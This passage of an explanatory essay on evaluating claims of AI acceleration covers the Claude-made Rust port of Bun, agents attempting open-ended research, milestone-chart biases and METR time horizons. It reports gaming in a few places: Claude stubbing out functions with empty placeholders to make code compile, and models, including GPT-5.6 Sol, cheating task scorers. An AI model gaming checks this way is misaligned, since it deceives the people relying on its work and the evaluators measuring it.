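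Sumner also describes his own part in the work. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, read over the resulting guides, and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once, costing about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner monitored them for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, the copies kept undoing each other's work. Later, when he asked for code that compiled (that the computer could turn into a working program), Claude replaced some troublesome functions with empty placeholders.

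If the only check had been whether the code compiled, those placeholders would have passed. Work can pass an automatic check without doing the job, and models have cheated this way on some of the tasks used to measure time horizons. Sumner had a much better check because Bun already had a test suite that worked whatever language Bun was written in. The new version passed the whole suite, with over a million individual checks on each of the main platforms, and Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted a test.

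Even so, the tests missed at least 19 faults that the port introduced, all of which the team has since fixed. Two other copies of Claude had also reviewed each change. They probably caught many faults, but reviewers that run on the same model as the programmer may miss the same mistakes.

Outsiders can verify some of this. Willison (2026) searched Anthropic's released Claude Code program and found the names of 563 Rust files, which confirms that the new Bun is in wide use. Sumner's own report is also worth reading, since details change in retelling. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports about 1,600 compiler errors, whereas Sumner reports about 16,000.

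Sumner's report leaves several things open:

- **Other attempts.** He doesn't say how many other large ports people at Anthropic tried with this model, or how those went.
- **The human comparison.** He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, but nobody tried. He also says that the realistic alternative was not to do the port at all, so the company didn't save three years of work that it would otherwise have paid for.
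- **Work after the 11 days.** The team went on to fix faults and complete 11 rounds of security review. He gives no total for the human hours.
- **Other projects.** Claude had a complete working program to copy and an excellent set of tests. Most software projects start without the first, and many never get the second.

The port is strong evidence that one expert with enough computing power can now translate a large, well-tested program in under two weeks. It is much weaker evidence about how fast AI can write new software, because someone first has to decide what that software should do.

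### Whether anyone has repeated it

Outsiders often can't repeat a laboratory's demonstration, because the model is unreleased or the computing costs too much. They can still test the broader claim on new tasks. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that this contribution isn't in OpenAI's 81-page system card (its technical report on the models). They ran their own experiment to test how well agents carry out research from start to finish.

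Some companies had answered that question by submitting AI-written papers to academic conferences. In one test, one of three papers scored well enough for a workshop. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Conference reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

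Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The agents couldn't find the answers online, which largely removes the problem of prior knowledge. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and extra computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded the paper it wrote.

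They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, even though 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. The agents' research judgement was much worse. One planned to explore ideas for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

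The team documented that it had intervened by fixing a bug in the harness, giving the agents an extra day, and asking them to make their papers more readable. It also repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days but otherwise failed in similar ways. The failures were therefore not limited to one model or harness, although a replication by a different team would be more convincing.

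Two rejections can't establish a failure rate, since an agent that succeeded half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The wide margin of failure and the detailed logs are better evidence than the number of rejections. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the papers' questions in their own way. Several members of the core team, including Kapoor and Narayanan, were known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team discloses this and has published the reviews and as much of the logs as it could without revealing the paper that is still private.

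Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest models. Their result is good evidence that the agents they tested couldn't take over open-ended research, but it doesn't rule out a large speed-up in laboratories where people choose the questions and agents do the engineering.

| Question | Answer that strengthens the claim | Answer that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone edit or stage the record? | Full logs, or labelled edits that don't affect the claim | Hidden edits, or inputs that differ from what viewers see |
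| What did people contribute? | A complete list of instructions, hints and corrections | Nobody can tell which parts people wrote or directed |
| What did someone already know? | The answer was unpublished and the AI had no access to it | The AI had the answer, or most of it, in its material |
| What harness and budget did it have? | Both disclosed, and the same for every system compared | Scores from different harnesses side by side |
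| Who verified the result? | Independent experts, or thorough tests that existed beforehand | Only the company, or a check that the AI could satisfy without doing the task |
| Has anyone repeated it? | Another team got similar results on new tasks | Others tried and failed, or nobody outside can try |

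## Reading milestone lists and trend charts

Sumner's port of Bun could pass every check on how a demonstration came about and still mislead as an entry in a list called "AI in 2026", because the list's author also chose the other entries. Trend charts have the same weakness, though it is harder to see. A chart's author chooses where the line starts and what the axes measure, and either choice can make the same progress look steady or explosive.

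### Kurzweil's countdown

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) forecast that machine intelligence would transform human life in a "Singularity" around 2045. His chart "Countdown to Singularity" is the best-known milestone list about accelerating technology, and it covers roughly four billion years, from the origin of life to the personal computer. Each point is an event. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago it happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. It took two billion years to get from the origin of life to cells, but only 14 to get from the personal computer to the World Wide Web.

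Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil reads as continual acceleration.

The chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out, so the blogger Kevin Drum extended its line to the present. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he reported that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend a line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) added that these charts were meant only to show past acceleration.

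He is right about the axis. It counts back from the present in powers of ten, so it never reaches today and cannot show the future. But that means the chart can only be judged as evidence about the past, and a list of milestones can appear to show past acceleration even if there wasn't any.

### A straight line from a steady pace

Imagine a world where exactly one important event has happened every year for 100,000 years. A historian wants a short list that spans the whole period and ends with something her readers remember. She picks six events:

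| Years before the present | Years until the next event on the list | Important events she left out in between |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 89,999 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 8,999 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 899 |
| 100 | 90 | 89 |
| 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 | – | – |

The gaps between milestones shrink from 90,000 years to nine, although the pace never changed. Each gap is nine tenths of the age of the earlier milestone, so the points form a perfectly straight line on Kurzweil's axes.

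*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) gives the general proof. If each event on a list is a fixed number of times as old as the next, the gap after an event is always the same fraction of its age, so plotting gap against age on log-log axes gives a straight line. The post argues that list makers space events this way because distant ones interest them less. Someone writing in 1600 might have listed several great events from the previous century that a modern writer would reduce to "the Reformation".

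Log-log axes also make a messy list look neat. *A Cute Gimmick* (Technology Liberation Front, 2006) points out that doubling or halving a number barely moves its point. On a chart that spans nine powers of ten, doubling a gap raises the point by about 3% of the chart's height. A point also can't stray far upwards, because the gap after an event can't be longer than the time since that event.

In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly argues that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. Someone could test this by collecting milestone lists written in 1800 and 1900. If events sped up, those lists should have roughly the same long gaps before 1800 as modern lists do. If writers favour their own time, the events on each list will cluster just before it was written.

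Human technology has obviously changed faster than biological evolution did, and the post on the special present suggests that population growth could explain much of the speed-up over the last two thousand years. So change may well have accelerated, but we can't use the chart to measure by how much, because an unknown part of its slope comes from the list-maker's choices.

### Fifteen lists that agree

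Kurzweil expected people to say that he had picked convenient events. He answered with a second chart that combined 15 lists, from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The combined lists showed the same trend. If 15 people had worked independently, their agreement would be good evidence that no single person's taste had produced the trend.

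The physicist Theodore Modis, who gathered the data, says in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that the 15 lists were not independent. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer supplied one list without dates, so Modis added them himself. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses. He admits that the other twelve lists heavily biased both of these. One list came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online, and the fifteenth was the average of 13 of the others.

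A similar list by Alexander Panov is a better example of independence. Korotayev (2018) reports in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* that Panov compiled it in Moscow while Modis was working in Geneva, that neither knew of the other's work, and that they used entirely different sources. This is good evidence against copying but much weaker evidence against a shared habit, because two historians in the invented world could work in separate countries and still both prefer recent events.

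Korotayev fitted a formula to Modis's milestones:

milestones per year = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − year)

The fitted rate becomes infinite in 2029. The fit has an R² of 0.999, where 1 would be perfect, and Korotayev calls it extremely accurate. But the invented historian's list fits the same kind of formula perfectly. Each gap in her list is 0.9 times the age of the event, so her rate is about 1.11 ÷ (years before the present). This rate becomes infinite on the day she writes.

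A list in which each milestone is half as old as the one before would give Korotayev's constant of about 2. Modis's 27 milestones run from ten billion years ago to five years ago, and on average each is about 2.3 times as old as the next. Modis took the year 2000 as the present, which is almost the same date as 2029 on a scale of ten billion years. The formula's result of 2029 may therefore reflect when Modis made his list rather than when a singularity will occur.

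### The same milestones as evidence of a peak

Modis himself draws nearly the opposite conclusion from this kind of data. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes 14 milestones since the domestication of fire, treats them as equally important, and calculates how much complexity each one added to human society:

added complexity = importance ÷ time until the next milestone

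Because importance is the same for every milestone, shorter gaps mean more complexity by definition, and any bias in the dates biases the result. Modis then fits a bell-shaped curve and finds that complexity is peaking around now. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, again reads the recent bunching of milestones as a sign that change may soon slow down. So one writer reads the bunching as the approach to a singularity and another as a peak, but both readings depend on whatever the list makers did to produce it.

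Modis made forecasts that can be checked. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he wrote that an exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. His own curve put the next one at around 2033. But by 2025 he was counting AI as a milestone comparable to the internet, and he now expects the next at around 2050. Another judge might have counted the smartphone years earlier. Nobody had said in advance what would qualify as a milestone, so the missing milestones are only weak evidence against the exponential trend, as is AI's early arrival against Modis's curve.

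### Building a fairer list

List makers can avoid this problem by writing the rule for inclusion before looking up any dates and applying it equally to every period. If the invented historian had taken one event from every 10,000th year, her list would have had equal gaps and shown the steady pace. For AI, a rule might be "every benchmark in this archive that appeared after 2017, with the date on which a model first matched skilled humans". Rodriguez's list of Claude's milestones doesn't follow any such rule.

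A fair list must also include what did not happen. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* argues that many technologies broke Kurzweil's pattern and that he doesn't mention them. In AI, benchmarks that no model has mastered yet are especially easy to leave out.

Suppose that five new benchmarks appear at the start of every year, and that AI always masters one of them after one year, another after two, and so on up to five. Someone who looks at the start of 2027 will find the following:

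| Benchmarks from | Mastered so far | Average time to master those | Share mastered within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5 of 5 | 3 years | 40% |
| 2024 | 3 of 5 | 2 years | 40% |
| 2025 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 years | 40% |
| 2026 | 1 of 5 | 1 year | too early to say |

A chart of only the mastered benchmarks would show the time to mastery falling from three years to one, even though nothing has sped up. The slow benchmarks from recent years are missing because AI hasn't had enough time to master them. Anyone who says that AI now beats new tests faster than it beat old ones should show the last column or a similar measure, because it gives each year's benchmarks the same amount of time and counts the ones AI failed to master.

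### How people read exponential growth

A chart that plots every measured model avoids some of these problems, but the reader still has to interpret the curve. Kurzweil thinks most people, including experts, expect the future to change at the pace they have recently seen. He gives the example of biochemists who took a year to transcribe one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish it within 15 years.

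Experiments support him on this. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, asked people to continue exponential series and graphs. A series like 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 grows about 2.7-fold at each step and passes 20,000 five steps later. In some tests, two thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with things that grow. Someone who extends a chart of AI progress by eye may therefore guess much too low if the growth continues.

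The usual solution is a logarithmic vertical axis, which turns exponential growth into a straight line that is easy to extend, but it can also make the data harder to interpret. In *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences*, Romano and colleagues (2020) showed Americans the same COVID-19 death figures on either a linear or a logarithmic chart. When asked which of two weeks had seen more deaths, about 84% of those with the linear chart answered correctly, compared with about 41% of those with the logarithmic one. The logarithmic group also made worse predictions. A reader of METR's chart could similarly take a straight line to mean that AI gains the same number of hours every year, when it means that the hours multiply by the same factor every year.

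Linear charts mislead in a different way, because they make an exponential curve seem to have a "knee" where it takes off. In an essay on the singularity, Modis draws one exponential at four vertical scales. The knee moves from time 70 to time 7 as he magnifies the scale, although the curve always grows by the same percentage. A writer who concludes from a linear chart that AI "took off in 2025" may only be describing the chart's vertical scale. It helps to ask for both linear and logarithmic charts of the data, since the linear one shows the size of the changes and the logarithmic one shows whether the growth rate changed.

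### Whether AI has a scale on which "faster" means anything

The objection that no AI measure has equal units also applies to the choice of axis. We don't know which axis measures capability, so the choice is more than a matter of taste. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at a little over five hours and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12. If capability were proportional to hours, this one update would have added more capability than all the work from the first computers up to Opus 4.5.

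That seems absurd. On a logarithmic scale the update is just over one doubling, which seems more sensible, but the data don't establish that every doubling is an equal gain in capability either. A mathematician may solve a problem in an hour that would take a student three weeks, but few people would say she is a hundred times as good at mathematics.

An index that combines many benchmarks still has this problem. To place models on a single scale, the people building the index have to assume how ability turns into scores, and a different assumption would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. Testers also keep writing new benchmarks to tell the current best models apart. If the new benchmarks separate similar models more sharply than the old ones, the same gain in ability can look larger.

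Some comparisons hold even when the scale changes. The order of the models stays the same and, less obviously, a sudden change of pace remains visible. Suppose a model's monthly scores are 10, 11, 12, 14 and 16, so the monthly gain doubles after the third month. If the true measure of capability is the square of the score, the readings become 100, 121, 144, 196 and 256, and the gain jumps from 23 to 52 in the same month. If it is the logarithm, the gain still rises by about 77%. Any smooth rescaling stretches or shrinks the gaps between nearby scores by nearly the same factor, so it can change the size of a sudden break but can't create or hide one.

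Whether gradual growth counts as acceleration can depend on the scale. The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 speeds up in ordinary units but is steady when measured in doublings. An abrupt break in the trend is stronger evidence that AI progress is accelerating, provided the test's tasks didn't change at about the same time. That condition is hard to meet because tests get harder as models improve.

### Scores that turn smooth gains into jumps

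The reply about sudden breaks doesn't work if the scoring itself bends sharply. Suppose an agent must get 20 steps right in a row, and one mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, its chance of finishing is its reliability per step multiplied by itself 20 times:

| Reliability at each step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
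| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If the agent's reliability on each step rose steadily from 75% by five points a year, the agent would look hopeless at the full task for two years and then seem to improve suddenly.

This idea became well known through an argument about "emergent abilities", which larger language models seemed to gain suddenly. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) found that over 92% of the claimed cases on one large set of benchmarks came from two kinds of score. Both were abrupt, and one gave no credit unless the whole answer was exactly right. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how many characters were wrong, the sudden jumps became smooth improvement. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition systems by choosing a harsh enough score.

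The models in that study are now very old, and later work found that some jumps don't come from the scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) used smooth scores and still found tasks on which models performed no better than chance until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold, and then improved.

An all-or-nothing score can be the right one. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a business owner doesn't care that an agent got 19 of the 20 steps right. For that owner, the jump from 4% to 36% is real and may decide whether she uses the agent, but it isn't evidence that researchers had started to make progress faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 also scores final answers as right or wrong, so the rise in scores from 5% to 97.6% shows that the models became far more useful for such problems, but doesn't show that their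 mathematical ability grew as suddenly.

### Where the trend line begins

Even with the axes settled, someone has to decide which years of data to use. METR's table from January 2026 gives three doubling times for time horizons, depending on the first year included. The table below starts from the 320 minutes that METR then gave for Claude Opus 4.5 and extends each trend by one year, using:

future time horizon = 320 minutes × 2^(365 ÷ doubling time in days)

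| Data from | Doubling time | Time horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | about 92 hours |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | about 37 hours |
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | about 19 hours |

The forecasts range from under two and a half working days to more than eleven, counting eight hours a day. After two years, the fastest trend gives about 1,570 hours, or roughly nine months of full-time work, while the slowest gives about 70 hours. All three trends come from METR's measurements, and a writer could cite any of them as "METR's trend".

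A trend chart can reasonably start with recent models or go back further. Recent data are more informative about current methods, but they cover fewer models, so a couple of unusual results can tilt the line. A longer series is steadier but includes models that worked quite differently. A chart should come with an explanation of why it starts where it does and how the forecast would change with another start. If only one starting year gives the dramatic result, that result mainly reflects the choice of year.

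Extrapolating any of the three trends also assumes that growth will continue. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls the careless version of this assumption the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double its weight in four months, but nobody expects it to keep doing so until college. Growth that meets a limit often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens.

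Exponential growth is hard to distinguish from the early part of an S-curve, which later levels off. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculates that when growth has reached 13% of its eventual ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15% higher than the S-curve. At half the ceiling, the exponential is twice as high. Noise in a chart could therefore hide the difference until growth was well advanced.

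Knowing that growth must stop somewhere doesn't let us work out the ceiling. Modis expected internet use to level off at 72% of the population in the United States, and to reach only 33% within ten years outside the US and the European Union. Internet use has since far exceeded both figures. The existence of a ceiling is a good argument against forecasts for the distant future, but it is almost no help in predicting next year.

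### Two points that alarmed people

People pay most attention to the newest point on a chart, which is often the least certain. For example, Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice the figure for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. He thinks the result did a lot to create the impression that AI progress was speeding up.

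The 95% confidence interval for that estimate was 5 to 66 hours. The lower end is below GPT-5.2's estimate of about six hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When the estimate was about 14.5 hours, his colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed it to something like eight or 20. METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. The hardest took people about 30 hours, so the tasks did little to limit the upper end of the interval.

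Many readers concluded much more from the chart than this. The Indian Express describes investors studying it intensely, optimists citing it as proof that machines would soon match skilled humans at most things, and worried readers citing it as a sign of catastrophe. METR's own researchers, who knew the measurements best, put the chance that an intelligence explosion would begin in 2026 at between below 1% and around 10%. If they are right, the risk is serious, but the more excited readers thought the chart had established far more.

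The same thing happened in May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". Marcus describes a wave of panic on Twitter, and a joke that time horizons would one day reach 580 times the age of the universe. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph. Marcus calls this a red herring, because the same tasks would still be a challenge if the chart required 80% success instead of 50%. But Wildeford was right that the 50% chart people were sharing could no longer measure how far Mythos had got.

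| Model | METR's estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The interval for Mythos lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6, so nobody could read the size of the improvement off the chart. The overlap doesn't mean the models were equally good. Both attempted the same tasks, so an unlucky choice of tasks would have affected both, and their order is more certain than either number.

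Record-setting points also tend to be overestimates. An interval of 5 to 66 hours corresponds to a typical error of about a factor of two in either direction. Suppose three companies release equally good models, each with a true time horizon of ten hours, and METR's errors for them are independent. The highest of the three estimates will typically be about 18 hours. People will share that estimate because it sets the record, and it will look like a leap even though no model was better than the others.

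The Mythos result also could not settle which trend line to use. METR tested Mythos about four months after Opus 4.5 came out. From a starting point of 320 minutes, the doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days predict roughly 14, 10 and 8 hours by then. The first two predictions fall inside the interval for Mythos, and the third falls about 20 minutes below it.

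## Comparing the claim with systematic measurements

METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos were imprecise, but METR gave both models the same tasks and counted their failures. In a systematic series, testers choose the tasks before they see any results, run every model on them under similar conditions, and report how often each one fails. If a company tested each year's repair agent on the same 200 software faults, and the agents repaired 10, then 60, then 110, they would clearly have improved. If the company only released a video of five successful repairs each year, the agents could have been getting better, getting worse or not changing.

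Fixing the tasks in advance stops testers from picking out flattering results, but the score still depends on which tasks were chosen. For example, an agent might complete 60% of well-specified tasks, such as "make this failing test pass", and 10% of vague ones, such as "make this program easier to maintain". It would score 55% on a benchmark where nine in ten tasks are well specified, but complete 25% of tasks in an office where three in ten are. Both figures would be accurate, with every failure counted.

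The choice of benchmark tasks tends to favour AI, because benchmark makers want tasks that a computer can mark. AI companies want such tasks too, for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for each success. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but companies find it harder to use for work such as deciding what to research next, where success is hard to define and may take a long time to show. The tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark are therefore often the ones that models can practise most. The resulting gap between test scores and usefulness is not new. Second Thoughts points out that by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most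 tasks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by collecting tasks that a program can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, used 170 of them. Sixty-six were single steps of software work that take a person between one and 30 seconds, and seven were machine-learning research problems that take at least eight hours. The other 97 were software tasks, mostly between these in length.

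METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long the successful ones take. AI agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve for each agent that predicts its chance of success from the human time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. The curve is logistic, which means that it has an S shape and runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. It is simplest to write in terms of odds:

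odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β (beta) measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even, so the agent has a 50% chance. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, which gives:

80% time horizon = h ÷ 4^(1 ÷ β)

Two invented agents with the same 50% time horizon of four hours can differ a lot elsewhere on the curve:

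| Time a skilled person needs | Agent A (β = 0.8) | Agent B (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | over 99% |
| 1 hour | 75% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 25% | 6% |
| **80% time horizon** | **42 minutes** | **2 hours** |

Agent B is much more dependable on short jobs, while Agent A is more likely to finish a very long one. Someone who reads only the 50% figure would think they were equal.

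A time horizon of four hours means that the agent's fitted chance of success is 50% on tasks like METR's that take a skilled person four hours. It doesn't mean that the agent works for four hours, since it may finish in minutes, or that it could do half of what an employee does in a morning.

The figure also depends on the set of tasks used. The AXRP episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. Later that month, METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The same model's time horizon became 5 hours and 20 minutes. METR (2026) attributes changes like this mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. If one model appears half an hour ahead of another, the two may therefore just have been tested on different sets of tasks.

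### The update of November 2026

By the autumn of 2026, this collection had also become too easy for the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reported METR's new evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

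On tasks with checkable answers, the length of task that models can finish kept growing. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months for the best models, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that rate, task length would grow about tenfold in a year.

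The results on judgement were much weaker. In one test, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers graded the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Accounts of the first test differ on how close the models came. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, whereas Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar. If Newsroom America is right, progress over that year was fast. But a few verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

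The 3.6-month figure is therefore limited evidence about AI taking over AI research. An AI doing that research would have to choose which experiments are worth running, and METR has measured rapid growth mainly on tasks where someone else has already made that choice.

### What the critics object to

Witkin and Marcus raise the most detailed objections to the time horizon. Some of these objections would change the number of hours, while others would change the trend, which matters more for claims about takeoff.

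#### The people who set the times

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin examines how METR timed the 97 software tasks in the original study. METR found the engineers it timed mainly through its employees' professional network. For these tasks it used 286 successful attempts, about three per task, and some people contributed several. Witkin considers this sample far too small and biased to represent software engineers in general.

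He also objects that METR paid by the hour, so people earned more by working slowly, but METR paid bonuses too. Engineers who succeeded received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone took, and the fastest received a further bonus twice that size. On a task that takes four hours on average, an engineer on $100 an hour would gain $100 by wasting an hour but could lose the $400 bonus for finishing fastest. That gives engineers a fairly strong reason to hurry, but only if they think they can win.

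If METR's engineers took twice as long as they should have on every task, every model's time horizon would be double its correct value, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that is proportionally larger on longer tasks is worse because it also changes the doubling time. For example, if doubling METR's recorded time corresponded to multiplying the proper time by only 1.74 (which is 2^0.8), a reported doubling time of four months would really be five, and the trend would be slower but still exponential.

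The timing of very long tasks is a weakness in these measurements. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has few long tasks and that the human times for them are more often guessed than measured. She doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally.

#### The tasks

The original study listed ways in which its tasks were easier than real ones. The tasks had automatic scoring, involved no other agents, seldom limited the resources an agent could use, seldom punished a single mistake, and took place in settings that mostly stayed the same unless the agent changed them. METR also rated tasks for "messiness", meaning how much they shared these difficulties of real tasks. Witkin points out that no model in the study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its main result.

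In its original study, METR found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. If that still holds, messiness lowers the line on the chart without making it less steep. But even METR's messier tasks were tidy compared with office work, where, as Lee notes, goals can change halfway through and colleagues may disagree about whether the work was done well. The new judgement tasks partly test this.

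Models may also have been trained on some of the answers. About a third of the collection that supplied the 97 tasks had public solutions, according to Witkin, and a model could repeat those solutions without being able to solve a new problem. This makes it harder to tell how much of a model's score comes from skill, though it can't easily explain success on the majority of tasks, whose solutions were never public.

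*How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 METR tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time, most of them cybersecurity contests and machine-learning work. Companies train hard on both for commercial reasons, so the paper suggests they could unintentionally raise their models' time horizons if the models improve more at those two skills than at software work as a whole. With only 14 tasks, each extra success also raises the success rate in that range by about seven percentage points.

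#### Time as a measure of difficulty, and the 50% bar

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the tasks themselves. In one, the solver has to match payments across currencies and time zones, following a 3,000-word specification that took experts nearly 24 hours to implement. But they object to ranking such tasks on a single scale of human time, and to judging models by the task length at which they succeed only half the time. They also say that METR's blog and tweets dropped the careful qualifications in its technical report.

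The time a task takes a human is an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Copying out a telephone directory, for example, takes days but is not hard. METR's method requires only that models fail more often, on average, as the human time rises. That is true of METR's tasks, but it might not be true of a collection that included many tasks like copying a directory. Cotra defends human time as the most useful way to make benchmark scores intuitive, which is a more modest claim than that it measures difficulty.

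The 50% bar is justified statistically because at that point a model has many successes and many failures on tasks of similar length, so a few unusual results matter less. To estimate a 99% time horizon, METR would need hundreds of short tasks and would have to be sure that almost none were faulty, because one broken task in 100 would limit even a perfect model to 99%. METR also publishes 80% figures, which are more relevant to anyone who can't easily check an agent's work. Neither bar supports the claim that models can be trusted with tasks of the stated length.

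### When a model cheats on the test

When a model passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, testers have to decide how to count the attempt. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, METR's estimate depended almost entirely on that decision:

| How to count attempts in which the model cheated | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours |

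METR didn't consider these figures robust. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the first and second figures are more than nine months of progress apart, and the first and third are well over a year apart.

For someone who wants the work done, a cheated attempt is a failure, so 11.3 hours is the most useful figure. It may understate the model's ability, because the model may have cheated on some tasks it could have completed honestly. Leaving out cheated attempts amounts to assuming that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length, which is too generous if models cheat mainly when they are stuck. Counting cheated attempts as successes makes sense only for measuring how well the model gets past the scorer.

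A very long time horizon should therefore prompt a reader to look for the rule on cheating before comparing it with another model's.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores

The time horizon comes from one organisation's tasks, most of them in software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader because it combines many benchmarks into one score per model. A simple average wouldn't work, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have been tested on all of them, so a model tested only on the easy ones would score highest.

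Epoch AI deals with this problem using item response theory, which designers of school examinations use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its analysis of whether AI has accelerated, it applies the theory to individual questions. The ECI uses the same kind of curve for whole benchmarks:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a discrimination. Discrimination (*a*) measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores.

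With a discrimination of 0.1, for example, a model with an ability of 140 should score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 130 and 27% on one of difficulty 150. A newer model that has taken only the harder benchmark and scored 50% must have an ability of 150, which puts it ten points above the older model on the same scale. With enough overlaps like this, the index can compare models from different years that shared few benchmarks.

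An ECI score doesn't show what work a model can do. Finding out what a model with 150 points can do that one with 145 can't requires going back to the individual benchmarks. A single score also hides uneven abilities, so a model that is brilliant at mathematics but writes badly could score the same as one that is decent at both. And because benchmarks favor tasks with clear answers, the index does too, however many of them Epoch AI combines.

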